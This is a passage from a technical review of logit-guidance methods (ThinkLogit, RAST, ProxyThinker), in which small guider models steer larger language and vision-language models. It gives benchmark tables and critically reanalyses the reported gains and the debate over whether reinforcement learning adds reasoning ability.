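Zhang and colleagues also tried two guiders trained by reinforcement learning. One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B was trained from the same small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on only one or two questions (the versions of the paper differ). It scores 13.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.1% on AIME 2025, slightly worse than the 32B target. Its guidance raised the target from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025, which is seven more correct answers out of 240 on each exam. The first preprint also has mixed results on problems easier than the AIME's. The guided target gained ten points on a set of harder MATH problems and nothing on the AMC.

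The other experiment starts from models that already reason at length. The target is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the small base is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the guider is DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was made by training the small base further with reinforcement learning. The subtraction cancels the style that both small models learned from DeepSeek-R1 and leaves what reinforcement learning added. The target's score rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. These gains are only four and seven answers out of 240, so they may be sampling error. The guider alone scores 30.0% and 23.8%, well below the target, so any real gains did not come from copying a better model.

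Zhang and colleagues present both experiments as emulating reinforcement learning on the large model. They did not train a 32B model with reinforcement learning for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that training's effect the guidance reproduces.

Replacing the 1.5B guider with the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised the guided Qwen2.5-32B's score from 22.5% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 62.2% to 69.9% on the AMC. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that guidance passes on reasoning ability as well as style. But they do not report what the 7B model scores alone, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured it at 33.3% and 68.4% under a similar token limit. Zhang and colleagues also used the 1.5B guider on targets from other model families, which requires a mapping between vocabularies.

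### Several attempts per problem

Guidance looks stronger when one correct attempt out of several is enough to count a problem as solved. On AIME 2025, both versions of ThinkLogit solve more problems in four attempts than the target does in 16. With 16 attempts each, ThinkLogit-DPO scores about 17 points higher than the target.

The target is the weakest model on that exam, so comparing against the guider is again more useful. The first preprint's pass@8 scores include the guider.

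| pass@8 | Guider alone | Target alone | ThinkLogit | ThinkLogit-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 46.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |

On AIME 2025, the guider solves 10 problems, plain ThinkLogit solves 11, and ThinkLogit-DPO solves 14. On AIME 2024, ThinkLogit-DPO has slightly lower average accuracy than plain ThinkLogit but solves 18 problems to its 15, because its correct answers are spread over more problems.

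### Longer answers without a guider

Guidance makes the target's answers about five times as long, increasing the average from 1,167 to 6,071 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used two methods that need no guider to test whether any method that kept the target writing would perform as well.

The first is budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *s1*. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds "Wait", so the model has to continue. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three. On AIME 2024, budget forcing raised their model's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems solved to 17. The benefit levelled off after about six interventions, and too many could send the model into a loop.

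Their model had already been fine-tuned on 1,000 long reasoning traces. Zhang and colleagues report that on Qwen2.5-32B without this fine-tuning, budget forcing lowered accuracy from 8.3% to 7.1% on AIME 2025 and from 57.2% to 49.1% on the AMC. The answers were about 8,000 tokens long, and the model often repeated its conclusion many times. ThinkLogit scored higher on both tests with fewer tokens, so length alone does not account for its gains.

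The guider can raise the probability of "Wait" in the middle of a calculation, and it keeps adjusting the probabilities for every token that follows. Budget forcing instead inserts "Wait" at the end of a finished solution, and the model then continues without guidance.

The second method puts one worked example with a long chain of thought into the prompt for the target to imitate. The example came from the data used for a later version of Muennighoff and colleagues' model. Answers again became longer, but accuracy was generally lower than ThinkLogit's and sometimes lower than the target's own. This is a weak test of prompting, since a different example, or several, might have worked better.

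### Counting reasoning words

To show that the guided target backtracks and checks its work, Zhang and colleagues searched its answers for the branching, backtracking and checking words on their lists. A program first reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "checking" counts as "check". The target alone hardly uses these words, but the guider uses many, and so does the guided target in mathematics, science and programming.

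However, the counts are averages per answer, and the guided answers are about five times as long. Common words on the lists, such as "but", "also" and "back", would appear about five times as often even if the style had not changed. Counts per thousand words would have shown whether the style changed as well as the length.

The lists also leave out "wait", the word that most clearly marks a reasoning model reconsidering. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that "wait" made up about 97% of the reflection markers detected in DeepSeek-R1's output. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) lists the most common reflection words in three other reasoning models, and "wait" is near the top for all three, along with "but" and "check", which Zhang and colleagues do count.

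Even a well-chosen list of keywords can miscount reflection. *ReflCtrl* (2025) compared keyword matching with the judgement of a language model and found that keyword matching counts a single stretch of reflection once for every keyword in it. Liu and colleagues, in their study of R1-Zero, used a short list of strong phrases and still found false positives. For example, one solution planned from the outset to increase a number "and check again", which describes a loop in a procedure rather than a second thought. They therefore counted an answer as reflective only if it contained a keyword and a language model also judged it reflective.

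Even perfect counts would show only that the target reflects more, not that reflection is why it scores higher. Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection improves accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Zero by sampling 100 answers to each question and comparing those that contained reflection with those that did not. For nearly half the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models do after they first reach a candidate answer. More than 90% of their reflections left that answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. That analysis does not cover corrections made before the first candidate, such as the guided target's switch from Python to algebra, and these may matter more. Nobody has done the same analysis on guided answers, so it is unknown whether ThinkLogit's gains come from correcting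 mistakes or from working more carefully in the first place.

### Three ways guided reasoning fails

Zhang and colleagues describe three failures, all on competition problems. They do not estimate how common each one is.

The first is a missing idea. The problem concerns all line segments of length 1 with one end on the x-axis and the other on the y-axis, like the positions of a ladder sliding down a wall. One of them, AB, runs from (1/2, 0) to (0, √3/2). Exactly one point C between its ends lies on no other segment in the family, and the task is to find the square of C's distance from the origin. The solution uses the curve that all the segments touch, called their envelope. AB touches it at C, which is (1/8, 3√3/8), so the answer is 7/16. The guided target wrote correct equations for the segments but never came up with the envelope. It derived the same condition repeatedly in different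 words for more than 1,000 tokens, then guessed. Because the repeated text contains many phrases like "Alternatively, perhaps", a keyword count would record it as frequent branching to new approaches.

In the second failure, the model misses a pattern because of one false statement. In the problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to find how many stack sizes up to 2024 let Bob force a win.

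Bob wins when the player to move is in a losing position at the start. A position is losing if every move from it leaves the opponent in a winning position, and it is winning if some move leaves the opponent in a losing one. With 0 tokens the player to move has already lost. With 1 token, taking it wins. With 2, the only move leaves 1, which the opponent wins. Continuing in this way gives:

| Tokens left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
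|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | loses | wins | wins | loses | wins | loses |

The losing positions are 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on, which are the numbers that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. From 1 to 2024, 404 numbers leave a remainder of 0 and 405 leave a remainder of 2, so the answer is 809.

The guided target worked through the positions one by one and correctly found that 21 is a winning position, because the player can take one token and leave 20. But it then ended its list of losing positions with "20, 21". This made the last gap 1, which it called "a bit irregular", and it gave up on the pattern it had almost found. At 22 it had to reason from two contradictory statements about 21. It kept testing stack sizes one at a time, which cannot reach 2024 within the token limit.

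The false entry would have led to a wrong answer even if the model had kept working through the problem. If 21 counts as losing, the same rules make 22 winning and 23 losing, and the later losing positions become 21, 23, 26, 28, 31 and so on. The gaps are still 2 and 3, but every number is off by one, and the total comes to 810. The model could have found the mistake only by going back to the earlier line about 21.

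Muennighoff and colleagues print a solution to the same problem from their own model, a fine-tuned version of the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-32B. It lists the losing positions correctly, identifies the alternating gaps and gets the correct answer, 809. One success and one failure are little evidence about the two methods, but a 32B model can clearly solve the problem. Under guidance, all three models receive the same text, so once "21" is in the list, each continues from a false premise. The logits at that token would show whether the error came from the target model or the logit difference, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

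In the third failure, the guided target keeps a wrong assumption. The task is to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as three-digit numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns, read downwards as two-digit numbers, add up to 99. The guided target assumed that the top digits and the bottom digits each add up to 9, since 90 + 9 = 99. But the bottom digits can carry into the tens. The two digits in each column must add up to 9, so all six digits add up to 27. The top digits must therefore add up to 8 and the bottom digits to 19. There are 45 ways to fill the top row with digits that add up to 8.

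The false assumption led the guided target to derive 18 = 9. It wrote that its constraints must be wrong, then spent the rest of its tokens rereading the question and rechecking the question's example grid. The top row of that grid is 0, 0, 8, which adds up to 8, so the example disproves the assumption.

Zhang and colleagues attribute some of this to the guidance, which they think keeps the target from stopping or guessing when it is no longer making progress. They suggest lowering α when the text starts to repeat, to help the target break out of the loop. But in their sweep, guidance at half strength throughout lowered the AMC score by about 26 points, though a brief reduction late in an answer might have a different effect. They also propose having the guider summarise intermediate results, which might help with slips like the one about 21. Another proposal is to give the model a Python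 interpreter; a few lines of code would solve the token game and the grid problem.

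## RAST: transferring the effect of reinforcement learning between model sizes

ThinkLogit's main guider learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. In RAST, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Ouyang and colleagues use only guiders trained by reinforcement learning. They hypothesize that this training changes the probabilities of a few tokens, mainly those a model uses to branch out, backtrack or check its work, and leaves the probabilities of the other tokens, which carry knowledge and routine steps, nearly unchanged. They infer that the change should depend little on a model's size, so a change measured on a small model should also suit a large one.

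That inference does not necessarily follow. Training could alter one token in twenty at every model size but alter different tokens in a 1.5B model than in a 32B model, because the two models have difficulty at different points.

The Qwen models for mathematics come from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, in which Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models with one simple recipe. They trained each model on about 8,000 problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The collection includes a trained 32B model, so Ouyang and colleagues can compare guidance with the same kind of training applied directly to the target.

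### The path coverage test

To test the hypothesis, Ouyang and colleagues took 50 answers that the trained 32B model had written to MATH-500 problems. They fed each answer to the untrained 32B model one token at a time and checked whether its top-ranked next token matched the one the trained model had written. The share of matches, which they call the path coverage rate, was 95.2% at 32B, 95.6% at 14B and 96.0% at 7B. They report that the mismatches were mainly tokens that signal branching, checking or backtracking.

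Much of this agreement would occur between any two competent models, because many tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict, such as the rest of a half-finished formula or a number copied from the line above. Ouyang and colleagues give no figure for an unrelated pair of models, so it is hard to tell how remarkable 95% is.

High coverage also does not mean that the untrained model could easily have found the remaining tokens. The trained model's MATH-500 answers average about 660 tokens, so 95.2% coverage leaves about 30 mismatches in each. After each mismatch, the test continues from the trained model's token, whereas the untrained model working alone would continue from its own. If the mismatches were spread evenly, its chance of matching the first 100 tokens would be below 1%. It would have to identify where to depart from its first choice and which token to pick instead, both of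 which the test supplies.

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with the guided 32B model, and coverage rose to 96.4%. Guidance therefore removed only about a quarter of the mismatches. Since guidance can raise accuracy on MATH-500 almost to the trained model's level, many of the remaining mismatches probably do not affect the answer.

### Results with three sizes of guider

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-32B as the target, with α = 1. The table gives accuracy in percent. Minerva has 272 undergraduate science problems, and OlympiadBench has 675 olympiad problems.

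| Test | Target alone | 1.5B guider | 7B guider | 14B guider | Trained 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 27.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.2 | 69.6 |
| Minerva | 21.0 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.1 | 36.7 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 44.9 |
| GSM8K | 93.1 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 |

Every guider raises the target's score on every test, and larger guiders raise it more. With the 14B guider, the target scores within a point of the trained 32B model on MATH-500, though the trained 14B model alone already scores 78.2%. On the AIME, the hardest test, the guided target still scores nine points below the trained 32B model.

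Ouyang and colleagues summarize these results with the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (guided target − untrained target) / (trained target − untrained target)

For the 14B guider, this rate is 12.1/12.7, or 95%, on MATH-500 and 15.0/24.3, or 62%, on the AIME. The paper's rate of 84.1% for the 1.5B guider on Minerva is wrong, since the accuracies give 4.1/12.6, or 33%. The other rates in the table match the accuracies to within half a point. Correcting the error lowers the 1.5B guider's average over the six tests from 36% to 27%, compared with 63% for the 7B guider and 85% for the 14B guider.

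The correction also weakens the claim that stronger targets generally recover more. With the 1.5B pair, recovery averages 45% for a 7B target, 37% for a 14B target and 27% for the 32B target. With the 7B pair, it drops from 84% for the 14B target to 63% for the 32B target. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap between target and guider may hinder transfer, which fits their figures better. They cite a 7B target that rises from 87.7% to 91.9% on GSM8K with the 7B pair as an example of a small gain. This is full recovery, because at α = 1 a target guided by its own pair becomes the trained model.

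All these rates depend on an uneven comparison, because Ouyang and colleagues decoded the untrained models greedily but sampled the guided and trained ones 32 times at temperature 1. The untrained 32B model solved one of the 30 AIME problems (3.3%), fewer than the 7B and 14B models. Zeng and colleagues tested the same 32B model and got 10.0% with greedy decoding and 4.5% averaged over 32 samples. With those baselines, the 14B guider's recovery rate on the AIME would be about 47% and 60%, respectively, instead of 62%.

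The gain is more certain than the rate, because 18.3% is well above all three baselines. Sampling at temperature 1 also lowered the AIME scores of every untrained Qwen model of 7B or more in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Greedy decoding may therefore have made guidance look less effective than it would have with equal settings.

Ouyang and colleagues also guided Llama-3.1-70B with an 8B pair from the same collection. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH-500, from 12.5% to 16.9% on the AMC and from 0% to 2.8% on the AIME. It rose much more on GSM8K, from 56.1% to 82.2%, which they suggest is because the guider trained on similar problems. As in proxy-tuning, part of this gain may also come from getting an untrained model to answer in the expected way.

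For programming, the target was a 14B Qwen model and the guider was a 7B model trained by reinforcement learning on code. With greedy decoding, guidance raised the score from 82.3% to 85.4% on HumanEval+, from 69.6% to 76.5% on MBPP+ and from 34.3% to 37.6% on LiveCodeBench. The HumanEval+ gain is only five problems, but the other two are between 25 and 30 each. Neither the Llama nor the programming experiment includes a trained version of the target, so there is no recovery rate for either.

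### Why some guiders transfer better

If training has the same effect at every size, the logit differences of different pairs should resemble each other. Ouyang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size:

similarity = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the logit differences of two pairs for the same text. The differences (−1, 3, −1) and (−0.5, 1.5, −0.5) have a similarity of 1, because the second is half the first, and two opposite differences have a similarity of −1. Ouyang and colleagues fed 50 of the trained 32B model's MATH-500 answers to each pair and averaged the similarity over all tokens. The more similar two pairs' differences were, the higher the recovery rate was.

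This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because there are only a few pairs to compare and the guiders closest in size to the target are also the strongest, so similarity and strength rise together. The cosine is also a flawed measure, since adding the same constant to all the guider's logits changes it without changing the guidance. It also covers the whole vocabulary, so tokens that no model would choose can influence it more than the few plausible ones.

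The 1.5B pair's poor results may not be due to size alone. Zeng and colleagues trained their smallest models with a simpler prompt because longer instructions had made training unstable. In a note to their results, Ouyang and colleagues say that their guidance prompt did not match the one used to train this guider, and they blame the mismatch for its smaller gains. In their appendix, they say instead that they followed the simpler training prompt. If so, the prompt was familiar to the 1.5B pair, but the target model received a different prompt than it did with the other guiders. Either way, the 1.5B and 7B comparisons differ in how well the prompts match as well as in size.

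When Ouyang and colleagues used three guiders at once, combining the differences from the 1.5B, 7B and 14B pairs, the 32B target scored about 75.6% on MATH-500, five points lower than with the 14B pair alone. They suspect that the three differences encode much the same behavior, so combining them adds little. If they added all three at full strength, the similarity could itself have lowered the score, since three similar differences would push the target about three times as hard as one.

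In a sweep on MATH-500 with a single guider, accuracy stayed high for guidance strengths α between 0.3 and 1.5 and peaked at 0.5. ThinkLogit was far more sensitive to α. The studies differ in too many ways to establish why, but a guider trained by reinforcement learning probably changes fewer of the target's tokens than a distilled one, so a badly chosen strength does less harm.

### Short answers, but varied ones

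ThinkLogit made the target's answers about five times as long. RAST often barely lengthened them, as these average numbers of tokens per answer show.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 567 | 1,447 | 783 | 758 | 1,103 | 276 |
| 1.5B guider | 685 | 1,418 | 1,024 | 800 | 978 | 333 |
| 7B guider | 615 | 1,033 | 896 | 635 | 870 | 308 |
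| 14B guider | 592 | 1,165 | 864 | 606 | 887 | 298 |
| Trained 32B | 659 | 1,184 | 940 | 656 | 992 | 307 |

With the 14B guider, answers were 4% to 10% longer on three tests and about 20% shorter on the other three. This guider gave the best accuracy on all six tests and the shortest guided answers on four of them. Some of the shortening may be because fewer answers continued past the solution, since Zeng and colleagues note that untrained models often fail to stop.

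These are ordinary worked solutions, not the long chains of thought that ThinkLogit produces. The trained 32B model also writes short answers, so the guided model matches it in this respect. RAST is therefore evidence that guidance can transfer better choices within a solution of normal length, but it provides little evidence about whether guidance can transfer long reasoning.

Ouyang and colleagues also report pass@k for up to 32 answers per problem, with the 14B guider. The guided target matched or beat the trained 32B model on all six tests, and sometimes beat the untrained target as well on MATH-500, the AMC and OlympiadBench. They suggest that combining several models makes the answers more varied. When they took the most common answer to each problem, the trained model did better on most tests, with the widest gaps on the AIME and AMC. The guided target therefore finds a correct answer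 to more problems, but that answer is less often its most common one.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or only elicit it?

Ouyang and colleagues start from the disputed view that reinforcement learning brings out what a model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compares models before and after such training with up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts increased. The tests included the SimpleRL-Zoo models that RAST uses. On Minerva, the untrained 32B model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

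Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but lose some rare ones. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it answered correctly. They also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve. ThinkLogit's distilled guider may therefore pass on abilities that RAST's guiders lack.

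Zeng and colleagues used the same training recipe and reached the opposite conclusion. Their trained Mistral-Small-24B scored 13 to 30 points higher than the untrained version for every number of attempts up to 128, which they take as evidence that training does more than rerank existing answers. The starting model may explain the disagreement. Mistral's answers almost never contained checking or backtracking before training, and about half did afterwards. Qwen's 7B and 32B models already checked and backtracked before training, which hardly changed how often they did so.

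This result supports the view that Qwen models already had the ability, but it also poses a problem for Ouyang and colleagues. If training barely changed how often the 32B model checks or backtracks, those behaviors are unlikely to account for most of its improvement.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 reasoning models with the versions their reinforcement learning started from, all of which could already reason at length. When the earlier version often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing within the token limit. In other cases, most of it came from more often solving problems that the earlier version could sometimes solve. Problems that the earlier version had finished eight times and always got wrong added at most 2.1 points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models appeared to solve, 3.5% still fit that description after further sampling or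 reading.

Other work finds some evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a trillion-parameter model was trained with reinforcement learning, its chance of solving a problem within 1,024 attempts rose early and then levelled off, while its average accuracy kept climbing. This suggests that training first widened the range of problems the model could solve, then made it solve them more reliably.

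The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats the need for an occasional correct answer as a formal limit on what reinforcement learning can add. The limit applies only when the model gets no help with its attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) avoids it by having a teacher give a little help on problems just out of the model's reach, so that some attempts succeed and training can reinforce them. This improved success within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary training did.

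Studies of models' internal workings also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training but significant by the end. The appearance of these features does not by itself show that the model can solve new problems.

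Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves individual steps until the model can combine them into solutions it could not reach before. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time. The ability would seem new to someone who sampled 16 answers from the original model, but probably not to someone who sampled several thousand, since a few of those would likely be correct.

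If the untrained target model can already solve a problem occasionally, logit guidance could help it do so more often. But occasional success does not show that a much smaller model can identify which tokens to favor.

### Correcting a few decision tokens

Several experiments from 2026 show that a few tokens can decide whether an answer succeeds. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a team at Alibaba studied the same untrained and trained 32B models as Ouyang and colleagues. The two models gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 98% of positions in the trained model's AIME answers.

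The team then let the untrained model write, but took the next token from the trained model wherever their probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. Changing about 38 tokens per answer, less than 4% of the text, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to 25%, the trained model's level. Putting about 29 of the untrained model's tokens into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back to 8%. Where the two models differed clearly, the trained model's first choice was among the untrained model's top three more than 90% of the time. Fine-tuning by imitation changed far more tokens, so this evidence applies less to distilled guiders like ThinkLogit's.

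In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple rules could find the right tokens. They used Qwen3-4B, which scored 10.0% on 120 AIME problems before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. The untrained model scored 18.4% when they used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

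| Change to the untrained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Begin every answer with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Begin with "Alright", then use its own first choice where the models differ | 14.7 |
| Use the trained model's first choice where the models differ | 18.4 |
| Force "Wait" at section headings that follow a formula | 4.5 |
| Force "Wait" whenever it is among the top five tokens | 6.3 |
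| Add 2 to the logit of the prefix "Re" throughout | 8.5 |

A single opening word recovers about a third of the gain without a guider. Neither ThinkLogit nor RAST includes this simple comparison, though ThinkLogit's warm-up rules out the opening word as the source of its gains.

The rules for "Wait" made the model worse because they interrupted reasoning that was going well. Raising one token's logit by a fixed amount did not help either. A guider's logit difference can be useful only because it changes with the text, so it can raise the logit of "Wait" in one place and lower it in another.

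The replacements that helped were also mostly ordinary changes of wording. Such changes made up three quarters of the replacements in successful answers to problems that the untrained model had failed 16 times, while openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up about 2%. This does not fit Ouyang and colleagues' view that training consists of adjustments to words that mark reasoning.

Like RAST, borrowing a few tokens kept answers varied. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the untrained one.

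*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of position matters. An 8B reasoning model corrected a 0.6B model that had not been trained to reason, at the positions where the two models' probabilities differed most. Correcting about 4% of tokens this way raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 13.0% to 29.1%. Correcting about 13% raised it to 52.4%, above the 43.4% of the 0.6B model's reasoning version. Replacing 25% of tokens gave only 26.4% when the positions were random and 25.7% when they were at the start of the answer.

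In all these experiments, the corrections came from a trained version of the same model or from a larger one. RAST takes them from a smaller model, which is harder, and its corrected recovery rates suggest that a 14B guider can supply most of them but a 1.5B guider cannot. A more direct test would be to count how often each small pair's logit difference favors the trained 32B model's token at the positions where the trained and untrained 32B models disagree. Ouyang and colleagues average cosine similarity over every position, so the few where the models disagree have little influence on it.

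## ProxyThinker: guidance for models that reason about images

ThinkLogit and RAST deal only with text. *ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applies logit guidance to vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. An image encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the tokens of the question. The output is still text, so the formula does not change. The target, the guider and the small base all receive the same image and text so far, and each processes the image with its own encoder. If both small models make the same error in interpreting a diagram, the subtraction should cancel it.

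The main experiments use greedy decoding and an α of 0.5, half the default strength in ThinkLogit and RAST. The version that Xiao and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 has some different results.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same questions

Xiao and colleagues made two guiders from the same small base model, Qwen2-VL-2B. They trained one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, both on 15,000 questions from *SAT* (2024) about the layout of computer-generated scenes. The target was Qwen2-VL-7B, and the test was CV-Bench, which has 2,640 questions about counting objects, their relative positions, their depth in the picture and the distances between them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

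| | Overall | Count | Relation | Depth | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small base, 2B | 25.1 | 47.0 | 14.8 | 1.3 | 31.3 |
| Imitation-trained guider alone | 61.0 | 59.8 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement-trained guider alone | 58.4 | 59.1 | 67.7 | 51.8 | 54.0 |
| Target alone, 7B | 62.7 | 61.4 | 80.0 | 60.3 | 48.0 |
| Target with imitation-trained guider | 62.5 | 62.8 | 73.4 | 61.5 | 51.5 |
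| Target with reinforcement-trained guider | 66.3 | 64.5 | 77.2 | 68.2 | 54.8 |
| Target fine-tuned by imitation | 63.4 | 59.6 | 78.0 | 70.8 | 45.0 |

The imitation-trained guider is the better model on its own, but it does not change the target's overall score. The reinforcement-trained guider adds 3.6 points, or about 95 questions. Its best result is on depth, where the guided target scores about eight points more than the target alone and 16 more than the guider alone. On distance, the guided target scores less than a point more than the guider.

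ThinkLogit's main guider also learned by imitation and still raised the target's scores, but it had copied long worked solutions. Each SAT question comes with two short answers to choose from, such as "left" and "right", so Xiao and colleagues' guider probably learned to name the answer at once. Its logit difference would then mostly affect the answer word, pushing the target toward a 2B model's answer about the picture without giving it a method for working the answer out.

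The reinforcement-trained guider had to write some reasoning before answering. Its training follows *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose prompt leads the model to solve the question step by step. The reward is one point for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked parts. The experiment therefore probably compares direct answers with reasoning first, as well as imitation with reinforcement learning. A third guider, trained to imitate worked solutions to the same questions, would have separated these two effects. The distinction also matters for the 2026 methods that train the large model on a small pair's logit difference.

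The small base model scored 1.3% on depth, far worse than guessing between two objects. Zhou and colleagues noticed that this model tended to write HTML code, a habit that reinforcement learning quickly suppressed. Much of what either guider learned may therefore have been how to answer in the expected form, which the 7B target could already do. That would explain why imitation added 36 points to the small model's score but none to the target's.

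Higher scores on CV-Bench do not necessarily come from better reasoning, either. When Zhou and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the instruction-trained version of the 2B model, its score rose from 55.6% to 66.0%, but its reasoning shrank to a generic remark before the answer. The score also rose to 65.4% when they froze the language part and trained only the rest of the model. Some of the target's gain could therefore come from a change in how the guider processes images.

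The ranking of the two guiders on their own is somewhat uncertain. In Zhou and colleagues' run, the reinforcement learning guider scored 59.5% and the imitation guider scored 57.8%.

### Larger targets and three guiders

For harder problems, Xiao and colleagues used the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL as targets and the 7B version as the small base. All three are instruction-trained, unlike ThinkLogit's main target, so there is less room for guidance to improve results simply by getting the target to answer questions properly. The guiders are three public models that other teams made from that 7B model.

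- OpenVLThinker-7B alternates imitation with reinforcement learning. Deng, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *OpenVLThinker*, first gave written descriptions of pictures to a text-only reasoning model and trained the 7B model on its solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning, used the result to write new solutions, and started again from the 7B model, for three rounds in all.
- ThinkLite-VL-7B, from *SoTA with Less* (2025), went through reinforcement learning on 11,000 questions that the starting model had found hard or impossible to solve with the help of a search procedure.
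- VL-Rethinker-7B learned to reconsider its answers. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning seldom produced this habit in vision-language models. They therefore added a phrase such as a request to verify the solution after some finished answers, let the model continue, and trained it to imitate the continuations that ended correctly.

Wang and colleagues also trained 32B and 72B models, so ProxyThinker can be compared with training the target directly. The table below combines results from the two versions of the *ProxyThinker* paper. MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision are collections of visual mathematics problems, and MathVision's 3,040 problems come from real competitions. R1-Onevision-Bench covers five academic fields, and MMMU tests college-level subjects. The conference version replaces MMMU with MMMU-Pro, a harder variant.

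| | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | R1-Onevision-Bench | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker-7B alone | 70.2 | 47.9 | 25.3 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 39.4 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B alone | 75.1 | 50.7 | 32.9 | 39.0 | 54.6 | 41.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B alone | 74.9 | 54.2 | 32.3 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 41.7 |
| **32B target alone** | 74.7 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 49.4 | 67.5 | 49.5 |
| with OpenVLThinker-7B | 77.4 | 53.8 | 40.8 | 53.0 | 67.1 | 51.8 |
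| with ThinkLite-VL-7B | 77.6 | 56.0 | 38.8 | 49.7 | 67.1 | 51.7 |
| with VL-Rethinker-7B | 78.1 | 55.3 | 39.2 | 52.5 | 67.1 | 52.8 |
| Trained 32B | 78.8 | 56.9 | 40.5 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| **72B target alone** | 74.8 | 55.1 | 38.1 | 50.4 | 68.0 | 51.6 |
| with OpenVLThinker-7B | 77.8 | 56.4 | 36.2 | 50.4 | 69.5 | 52.4 |
| with ThinkLite-VL-7B | 78.7 | 57.2 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 69.0 | 51.7 |
| with VL-Rethinker-7B | 78.1 | 58.6 | 39.5 | 54.4 | 68.5 | 53.1 |
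| Trained 72B | 80.3 | 61.7 | 43.9 | 57.9 | 68.8 | 55.9 |

Excluding MMMU, the guided 32B target beats both the unguided target and the guider alone in 14 of 15 cases and ties with the unguided target in the other. Most gains are between one and four points.

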